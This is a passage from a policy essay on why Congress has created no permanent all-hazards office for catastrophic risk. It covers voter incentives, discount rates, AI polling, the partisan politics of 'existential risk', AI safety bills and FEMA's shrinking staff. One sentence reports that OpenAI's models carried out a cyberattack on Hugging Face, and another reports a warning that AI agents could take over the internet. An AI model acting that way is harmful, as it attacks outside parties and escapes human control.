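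Prevention wins few votes under either explanation, but a standing body might do more about one than the other. Informing the public better may not help much if voters are short-sighted. But if voters lack a way to check whether prevention is worthwhile, independent assessments could help, and an office with access to other agencies' information could produce them.

The study is also limited to presidential elections, and its data end in 2004. A preliminary look at Senate elections also found almost no reward for preparedness, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. The disasters in the study were common. In 95% of cases, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before an election. Voters who had recently seen floods and storms still gave no credit for preparing for them, so it would be surprising if they gave more credit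 for preparing for a supervolcanic eruption.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

The public often fears vivid dangers more than experts do, but Wiener (2016) argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. According to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of Wiener's lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, societies can solve a commons problem by learning from experience and organising. But a catastrophe that happens once in thousands of years offers no experience to learn from, and one that ends civilisation leaves nobody to apply the lesson.

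Wiener identified three sources of neglect. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a supervolcanic eruption. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may not feel much worse than a million. Finally, the threat of punishment or lawsuits is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe could leave no court to judge those responsible, or do more damage than any company could pay for.

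He concluded that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, justifies acting in advance. He also gave a warning that applies to any new office. A precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, so someone has to compare the risks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed Americans about a wide range of dangers to life and found that they judged the relative size of the risks well. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But those perceptions explained little about which risks people wanted the government to address. Their views about the victims and about what government ought to do mattered more. This held across parties and levels of education.

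Friedman's result doesn't apply directly to catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no death counts to check people's estimates against. Still, it suggests that publishing better probabilities may not create much demand for a new office. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* examines public views of the six dangers listed in the 2022 Act and complements the expert assessment by Willis and colleagues. However, people's perceptions of those dangers only partly explain what they want the government to do about them.

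### Beneficiaries who cannot vote

Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm cannot vote in the United States. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a programme that reduced the chance of a worldwide famine would mainly protect foreigners. Other countries can benefit without paying for it, which gives each government a reason to wait for the others to act. Future generations cannot vote either, and human extinction could prevent the births of far more people than are alive today.

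This explains why a government would spend less than the whole world would want, but not why the United States spends so little to protect its own people. A hazard with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing a tenth of all Americans would kill 34,000 of them a year on average. A programme that removed one hundredth of that risk would save an average of 340 American lives a year. Federal agencies value a life at around $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, so the programme would be worth more than $4 billion a year, even without counting the benefit to foreigners or future people.

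The calculation depends on the 0.1% figure, and for several hazards nobody has a reliable estimate. Still, Americans living now would gain enough from modest work on catastrophic risk to justify it, if they could see the benefit.

### What federal rules make of distant harm

Federal agencies also give less weight to harm far in the future. Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of major regulations, uses discounting, which converts a future cost into the sum that would have the same value today. A harm *H* that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of *H* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate.

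Under the 2003 version of the circular, agencies were to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate was based on what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the higher one on the average pre-tax return to private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2%, and lower rates still for the distant future. The change reduced the gap between the weight given to present people and the weight given to future people. The new version also gave agencies more room to count effects on people in other countries. Under the 2003 version, they were to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report foreign effects separately.

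In an executive order on deregulation on January 31, 2025, President Trump directed OMB to replace the revision with the 2003 version. The choice of discount rate greatly changes the present value of a $1 billion harm a century away.

| Discount rate | Harm 50 years away | Harm 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 million | $138 million |
| 3% | $228 million | $52 million |
| 7% | $34 million | $1.2 million |

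At a 7% discount rate, an agency would not spend $2 million today to prevent a certain loss of $1 billion a century from now, but at 2% it would spend up to $138 million. The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, but the standard rates still apply.

Discounting matters far less for a catastrophe that could happen at any time. A hazard with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, one of the thresholds Willis and colleagues used, has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, starting this year. Over the next century, those losses have a present value of about $431 billion at a 2% discount rate and $143 billion at 7%. The lower rate makes the present value three times as large, compared with 120 times for a harm exactly a century away. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for slow climate change than for nuclear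 war or an engineered pandemic.

The discount rate in Circular A-4 also explains little about why Congress has not created a standing body. The circular governs how agencies analyze regulations and does not bind members of Congress when they vote on an office. Congress passed the 2022 Act while the 2003 version was in force, and it did not create an all-hazards office while the 2023 revision was in force. A high discount rate could weaken the case for a particular rule, such as one on laboratory safety, but members have shorter horizons for reasons unrelated to OMB.

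### Offices that arrived without public demand

A risk can get a federal office even if it wins few votes. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years, and NASA later set up an office for the work. Congress acted even though no asteroid has caused a mass disaster in recorded American history, and it is hard to imagine a senator losing a seat for neglecting asteroid detection.

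In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, while 12% said the same about sending people back to the Moon. But survey approval does not measure salience, which is how much voters and politicians notice an issue and act on it. Members of Congress could support asteroid detection without risk, though few could expect it to win them votes.

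Legislation on volcanoes followed a similar pattern. In March 2019 Congress authorised a national volcano early warning system, run by the Geological Survey, as part of a large law on public lands. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, which has many active volcanoes, chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law.

Both programmes had advantages that could make up for a lack of votes. They were cheap, they suited an existing agency, and scientists could name a concrete task, such as cataloguing objects above a certain size. Each also had a small group who cared deeply about it. An office for all hazards would have a less definite task and affect many agencies, so it probably needs more political support than an asteroid survey did.

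The 2022 Act is another exception, because Congress passed it without any visible public campaign. Congress can therefore act without public attention, but the lack of attention favours measures small or uncontroversial enough to pass without it. It also makes those measures easy to neglect afterwards, since voters are unlikely to complain when an official misses a deadline for a catastrophe plan.

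### Concern about AI and the demand for institutions

Artificial intelligence allows the opposite test, because the public now worries about it a great deal. Elsey and Moss estimated from a survey that, as recently as June 2023, most American adults did not actively worry about its negative effects.

By September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which people also feared AI's effects on politics and the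 economy, more than they feared climate change or cyberterrorism.

AI is also an exception to Wiener's pattern, in which experts worry more than the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that registered voters considered existential risks from AI more likely than AI experts did. The pattern may depend on whether people can picture the danger. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that people relate AI to the film *Terminator*. People also use AI themselves, while few have any experience of supervolcanoes.

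People want the government to act on this concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This result is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback. In the same poll, 91% called it important to establish guardrails. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

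Those majorities favour rules, but that does not necessarily mean they favour a permanent office. A person can want safety standards without caring whether the Commerce Department, a new agency or a private laboratory checks them. The closest evidence on institutions comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. When respondents were asked who should determine the development of AI at or above expert level, national regulatory agencies were among the three most popular choices, along with international and independent scientific organisations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead regulation, a much narrower majority than the one for safety standards.

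Low trust in government is one reason for the gap. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reported a lack of confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue, but few thought either party was better at dealing with it. People who want regulation but doubt the government can do it well may prefer strict rules for companies to a new office with wide discretion. As long as neither party has an advantage on AI, politicians can't be sure building an institution would win them votes.

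Voters also weigh their concern about AI against everything else they care about. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Someone can be very concerned about AI and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. Pollsters measure this concern by asking about AI directly, which makes the issue look more important than it is when people vote.

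The public is worried about AI but has not asked for a particular institution, and the federal response so far is consistent with that. Trump responded with a temporary task force, and the centre that tests AI models still has only a small budget. Public concern has put AI on the president's agenda, where supervolcanoes have never been, but it has not yet produced a permanent, adequately funded office.

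It is too early to conclude that salience makes no difference, because most of the polling is only months old and Congress usually needs longer than that to create an agency. The members who take office in January 2027 will be the first elected since these polls. If they do create a body, public concern about AI suggests it would cover AI alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Neither worry gives a voter a reason to ask for an office that also covers volcanoes, and a sponsor who added volcanoes would have to deal with more committees and agencies without gaining any obvious votes.

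## How existential risk took on a partisan meaning

A bill for a standing body needs votes from both parties, or at least no organised opposition from either. In 2022 neither party had an obvious reason to object to the term "existential risk". By autumn 2026 a Republican president had called the fear of catastrophe from AI a hoax and accused Democrats of spreading it, while a Republican senator was pressing for a vote on a bill to guard against such a catastrophe.

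### A Republican bill in 2022

Rob Portman's bill attracted Republicans who often disagree with one another. John Cornyn of Texas became a cosponsor on August 6, 2022, along with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs lists Josh Hawley, James Lankford, Mitt Romney and Rick Scott as the Republicans present when it approved the bill by voice vote.

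That vote is limited evidence of agreement, because Ron Johnson and Rand Paul, two Republicans on the committee who often oppose new federal programmes, were not on the list. But the committee's case for the bill had little partisan content. It relied on the government's intelligence forecasters and on the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes surveys of catastrophic risks.

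### Longtermism and the fall of FTX

Much of the academic work on existential risk came from people sympathetic to longtermism, the view that benefiting people in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Some philosophers reply that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Others doubt that anyone can predict how present actions will affect people centuries from now, or think it reckless to base policy on tiny probabilities multiplied by huge numbers.

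The case for a federal office for catastrophic risk can be made without longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do, even if it counts only people alive today. They advised longtermists to make the cost-benefit case in politics, because voters would not accept the sacrifices that longtermism could demand.

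Sam Bankman-Fried, longtermism's best-known donor, did it more political harm than its philosophical critics had. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and publicly gave about $40 million to candidates and political groups in the 2022 elections, mostly on the Democratic side. He later claimed to have secretly given similar sums to Republicans. His foundation funded work on AI and pandemics, with MacAskill as an adviser, and his brother ran a group that lobbied Congress for pandemic spending. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The fraud gave critics a reason to distrust the people and money behind the cause, although it has no bearing on how dangerous pandemics are.

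In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had paid for AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. A nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. Critics told Bordelon that the network was pushing Congress to focus on speculative dangers and to adopt rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent.

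Two months later Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND was then preparing the first catastrophic risk assessment under the 2022 Act, but the Department of Homeland Security sponsored that work, not Open Philanthropy. Private money for congressional expertise also comes from more than one side of the debate. Bordelon found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress.

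### Objections from the left

Critics on the left were already attacking the study of existential risk before FTX failed. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own moral ideals into the definition of existential risk. Some in that group counted a failure to reach a technologically advanced future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Cremer and Kemp did not deny that civilisation could collapse, but they worried that unaccountable experts might use such a danger to justify drastic measures, including mass surveillance. They wanted a wider range of people to help judge the risks.

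Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas drive both the race to build very powerful AI and the warnings about it. In their view, the race already harms people by exploiting workers, producing biased systems and concentrating power, while its leaders present themselves as humanity's protectors.

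A more common objection is that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. An essay in Undark argued that discussing a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than fixing the damage their products already do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the objection internationally, arguing that wealthy groups in the global North protect themselves from imagined suffering while ignoring real suffering elsewhere. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

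*Big bang, low bar* answers that editorial with a principle from risk management. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, so a danger can deserve attention even if it is speculative. This principle supports investigating a risk, but it is little help in deciding how much money to take from other problems.

The distraction argument also depends on causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one by one. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increased hype about AI and investment in it, which drew attention away from current harms. A simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT increased both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk increased investment, someone would still have to show that this made governments or companies neglect present harms.

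### An experimental test of distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

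The headlines about existential threats made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

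In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

The study is therefore good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It cannot show what years of such coverage would do, or how a congressional committee divides its hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. A new federal office, for example, could take money from existing programmes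 even if voters cared equally about both.

### Objections from the right

The main objection on the right is that talk of existential risk gives governments a pretext for control. The investor Marc Andreessen made this objection in two widely read essays in 2023. In the first, he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which both sincere reformers and profiteering bootleggers supported. In his comparison, the reformers are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, called "doomers" by their opponents, and the bootleggers are large AI companies, which would benefit because heavy rules would keep out smaller competitors. In the second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed ideas that he blamed for a long campaign against technology. He put "existential risk" first, in a list that also included sustainability and tech ethics, causes that many conservatives already associated with the left.

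Some writing about existential risk gives people reason to fear central control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that if a future technology let small groups cause mass destruction, preventing it might require intensive surveillance and effective global government. Bostrom presented this as a conditional argument and discussed the dangers of such surveillance and government. The investor Peter Thiel has argued that people frightened of catastrophe may accept a single world state, which he considers a greater danger than many of the risks it would be meant to prevent.

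Republicans adopted these arguments as policy when the Biden administration began to regulate AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their most powerful AI models. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so when he returned to office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks later blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

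The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Requiring a federal licence for every advanced AI model would concentrate power in Washington, and large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. The interagency committee in the 2022 bill could not have licensed or banned anything. An office that compared hazards and planned for food shortages would have no more control over private business than the agencies it advised. Opponents could reply that offices tend to gain powers over time, as the National Security Council staff did.

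A federal office might answer part of the left's objection about unaccountable experts, because Congress can question federal officials and cut their budgets but has little power over a foundation that funds research. The public would still have to trust whoever chose the office's experts.

### Climate change and the word "existential"

Democrats had meanwhile made "existential" a familiar word for climate change. Biden used it throughout his presidency, and in September 2023 he told reporters in Hanoi that warming above 1.5°C was more frightening than nuclear war. Few subjects divide the parties as sharply as climate change. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat to the country.

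In the first assessment under the 2022 Act, Willis and colleagues did not classify climate change as an existential risk, and they attributed some activists' use of the term to values and worldviews. Pielke pointed out that the assessment did not mention that the president and agencies such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had also used the term, and he thought the omission was probably good politics.

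Sponsors of single-hazard bodies, such as the asteroid office, can avoid this dispute, but a sponsor of a new all-hazards office would find that harder. The 2022 Act names abrupt climate change as one of six threats, so an office that left it out would not cover everything on the law's list. Including it gives some Republicans a reason to see the office as climate policy under another name.

### President Trump's statements in autumn 2026

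Trump's view of AI was unsettled before he returned to office. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump’s Anti-Regulation Pitch Is Exactly What the AI Industry Wants to Hear* (2024) described him as delighted by what language models could do but alarmed by deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. In early September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, the leaders of several AI companies called for more government oversight. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story.

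On September 13 Trump warned against slowing AI down but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he took a much harder line in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Basu noted that he grouped the alleged hoax with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP story, reports that he also compared it to warnings about climate change.

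One of Trump's arguments conflicts with Andreessen's. Trump asked why an industry's leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them, while Andreessen argues that large companies want rules because they would profit from them. Both could be right about different rules or companies, but the same rule can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition.

Trump softened his tone after creating a temporary task force on AI in October. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in an interview broadcast on November 8, five days after his party lost both chambers of Congress. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, provided regulation did not leave the United States far behind China.

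On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing. News agencies disagree about a word in his next sentence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), which relies on AFP, has "globalist" instead. Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict American rules, whereas opposing "globalist" regulation would mainly rule out international ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took the remark to be about global rules. In both versions he went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so neither suggests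 much enthusiasm for binding rules at home.

These statements are less contradictory if the issue is who controls the safeguards. Trump has accepted that AI has dangers and has been willing to tolerate safeguards he chooses, but he has rejected limits that other people would set. That position is much more compatible with a task force that reports to him than with a permanent office whose legal powers he could not withdraw.

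### Party differences among voters

Republican and Democratic voters have not split over AI as their leaders have, at least so far. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup found the same year that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. The AP-NORC poll of October 2026, which came out after Trump's "hoax" posts, still found that majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast.

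The parties differed more on trust. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats usually favour regulation more than Republicans do, so the gap probably reflects who was president. Each party's voters could likewise trust a new office less when the other party runs it.

Public opinion could still divide along party lines. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's positions. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, but within a few years most of the party's national leaders opposed one. A few weeks of posts about AI are not enough to show whether Republican voters will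 make a similar shift.

### Whether different words would help

Advocates often suggest replacing "existential risk" with "national security" or "resilience". Senator Hawley did something similar in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), his office's announcement of an AI testing bill, where the stated concerns are national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. The wording shows what one Republican expects to appeal to his voters, but not whether it does.

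Researchers do not seem to have tested such wording for an all-hazards office. The closest experiments concern climate change, and their results are not encouraging. Teresa Myers and colleagues (2012) had Americans read articles that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. The national security version appeared to anger people who already doubted climate change, while the public health version did better. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) tested several justifications for climate policy, such as jobs and health, and found that they hardly changed support.

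Climate change was already a partisan subject when these researchers tested it, and new wording may work better on supervolcanoes or power failures, where few people have a party position. Wording also can't hide what a bill would do. A senator who objects to giving a White House office power over other agencies will object to a "resilience" office with the same power.

### Bipartisan bills on AI risk

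Members of both parties have continued to sponsor bills on severe AI risks. Several would have created or strengthened a federal body.

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Federal role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Maria Cantwell (Democrat), Todd Young (Republican) | A basis in statute for the AI Safety Institute | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024; lapsed in January 2025 |
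| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Mitt Romney (Republican), Jack Reed (Democrat) | A safety review office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed about two weeks after introduction |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | A testing programme in the Energy Department | No action listed after introduction |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Senate negotiators | Power for the commerce secretary to demand proof of safety precautions | Under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |

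Romney and Hawley link these bills to the 2022 Act, since both were present when the Senate committee approved the interagency committee. Romney's bill dealt with AI that could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He was about to retire, as Portman had been two years before.

Hawley's bill goes further and would bar companies from releasing an advanced AI model for commercial use until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). FedScoop contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from Biden's emphasis on safety. Although the Energy Department would run the programme, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, favours light regulation. The American Institute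 of Physics's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists Blumenthal as the only cosponsor.

The alarm of September 2026 briefly improved the prospects for legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story, describes negotiations over a "duty of care", a legal obligation for AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Overriding state laws has divided Republicans before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state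 AI regulation from a budget bill.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal also asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, went further by proposing a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would be permanent but would cover only one hazard. Some politicians on the left had evidently stopped treating the danger as a distraction.

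The divisions run within the parties as well as between them. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a state bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 after opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, then a prominent Trump supporter, had backed the bill. In October 2025, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely.

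### Whether partisanship explains the missing office

Partisanship is a poor explanation for the loss of the interagency committee, mainly because the loss came first. The drafters had removed the committee by October 11, 2022, a month before FTX went bankrupt, a year before Politico's reporting and Andreessen's manifesto, and almost four years before Trump's posts. Democrats were already calling climate change existential, but Republicans still sponsored a bill that used the word in its definitions. The FTX scandal did not stop Congress from enacting the weakened version six weeks after the bankruptcy.

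Partisanship probably matters more now. A president who objects to an office can veto the bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Democrats will have majorities in January 2027, but far fewer than two-thirds of the seats. Republican senators who might support an office also have to consider whether their voters would see it as a rebuke to Trump. Hawley's bill shows that some will take that risk for AI, but an all-hazards office would win them less public support.

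The period between the 2022 Act and Trump's return is harder to explain by party conflict alone. Democrats held the White House and the Senate in 2023 and 2024, and Congress still did not create an all-hazards office. The idea had also lost its main Republican advocate when Portman left the Senate in January 2023. Peters did not run again in 2026, so neither original sponsor will be in the Senate when the new Congress meets.

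## The shrinking of federal preparedness since 2025

Cuts to federal preparedness can make a new all-hazards office harder to build. Such an office would probably begin with a few dozen people inside a larger agency, most obviously FEMA. It would hire people who have planned for hurricanes, outbreaks or radiological attacks, most of whom learned that work in government. It would also depend on other agencies for disease surveillance, intelligence and power grid protection. Since January 2025, FEMA has shrunk and lost many of its most experienced officials, and the Trump administration has cut several of those other agencies.

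### Moving preparedness to the states

On March 18, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. Its main policy is that states, local governments and individuals should do more of the work of preparing for disasters. The order required the national security adviser to review federal policies on preparedness, continuity of government and critical infrastructure.

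For infrastructure, the order called for a shift from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. Instead of building general capacities, such as backup power, that would help after almost any disaster, planners would concentrate on the threats with the highest expected damage. That could favour preparing for catastrophes, since even a small chance of an enormous loss amounts to a large expected loss. But nobody has reliable probabilities for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and officials can defend spending on floods much more easily.

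The order also called for a National Risk Register, which would quantify natural and deliberate threats to national infrastructure and help set federal budget priorities. The 2022 Act requires nothing so closely tied to spending. The register was due in mid-November 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether the White House has finished it. It would cover threats to infrastructure rather than to civilisation as a whole, and a later president could drop it.

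A week after the order, Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, sent DHS a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA". The memo listed functions to reform, transfer or abolish, possibly by late 2025, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Carrier Management (2025). In May 2025, Hamilton told a House committee that FEMA should survive, and he lost his job a day later, according to NHPR's *FEMA acting chief David Richardson departs after 6 months on the job* (2025).

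### FEMA's losses in figures

Hamilton's replacement, David Richardson, was a former Marine artillery officer with no experience of disaster management. In NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026), Richardson said he had arrived with a plan to cut the headquarters from about 6,000 people to no more than 2,000 by November 2025. DHS never approved the plan, and Richardson resigned late that year.

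FEMA had four acting heads between January 2025 and July 2026, the highest turnover in at least 15 years, according to GAO's August 2026 audit, *FEMA Workforce*.

| Period | New hires | Departures | Hires minus departures | Average number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 3,952 | 2,767 | +1,185 | 22,855 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 4,275 | 2,791 | +1,484 | 23,863 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 2,907 | 4,321 | −1,414 | 25,134 |
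| October 2025 to mid-May 2026 | 134 | 2,545 | −2,411 | 21,742 |

The average for fiscal year 2025 looks high because that year began in October 2024, before the cuts, so monthly personnel records show the fall more clearly. Frank reported that FEMA's staff shrank by 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, the lowest number since April 2020. The hiring freeze caused much of the decline. FEMA normally hires more people than it loses, but from October 2025 to mid-May 2026 it hired only 134.

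FEMA's senior staff shrank faster. The agency usually has 95 to 100 senior executives and had been losing about 13 a year. Between January 20, 2025 and January 10, 2026 it lost 58, only 24 of them through the administration's workforce reduction programmes. Senior executives are the people most likely to know how to set up a new office and get other departments to cooperate with it. FEMA also expected to have fewer reserves for the 2026 hurricane season, with about 240 volunteers available from other parts of the government, down from 600 a year earlier.

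In May 2025 FEMA rescinded its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026. The memo cancelling it said the plan's goals had no connection to the White House's priorities or to FEMA's mission. Officials intended to write a new strategy that summer but had not issued one by July 2026. They were waiting for a council Trump had appointed to review the agency, and told auditors they were "wandering around in the dark".

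FEMA's own offices recommended keeping about 23,000 employees, but the fiscal year 2026 staffing plan that FEMA sent to DHS in December 2025 proposed 11,383. GAO found conflicting explanations for the lower figure and no sign that anyone had based it on the work FEMA has to do.

FEMA was understaffed well before 2025, with a gap of about 35% at the start of fiscal year 2022. In November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% of its main disaster workforce was available to deploy. An agency stretched this thin by two hurricanes was not ready for a nuclear war or a global famine. Staffing had been improving, though. The number of disaster specialist groups with less than 70% of their target positions filled fell from 13 of 23 in October 2023 to nine in November 2024. FEMA suspended the targets in 2025.

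The auditors recommended that FEMA write a new strategic plan, analyse its staffing needs and base its annual staffing plan on the results. DHS agreed, but intended to wait for a confirmed administrator before starting the first two. A FEMA spokesperson said the agency was ready for the hurricane season, according to Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*. But E&E News' *Trump appointee raised alarm about FEMA’s ‘increased operational risk’* describes memos from early 2026 in which Victoria Barton, a Trump appointee and FEMA's head of external affairs, warned DHS that the agency might enter the season without the "clarity and discipline" it needed.

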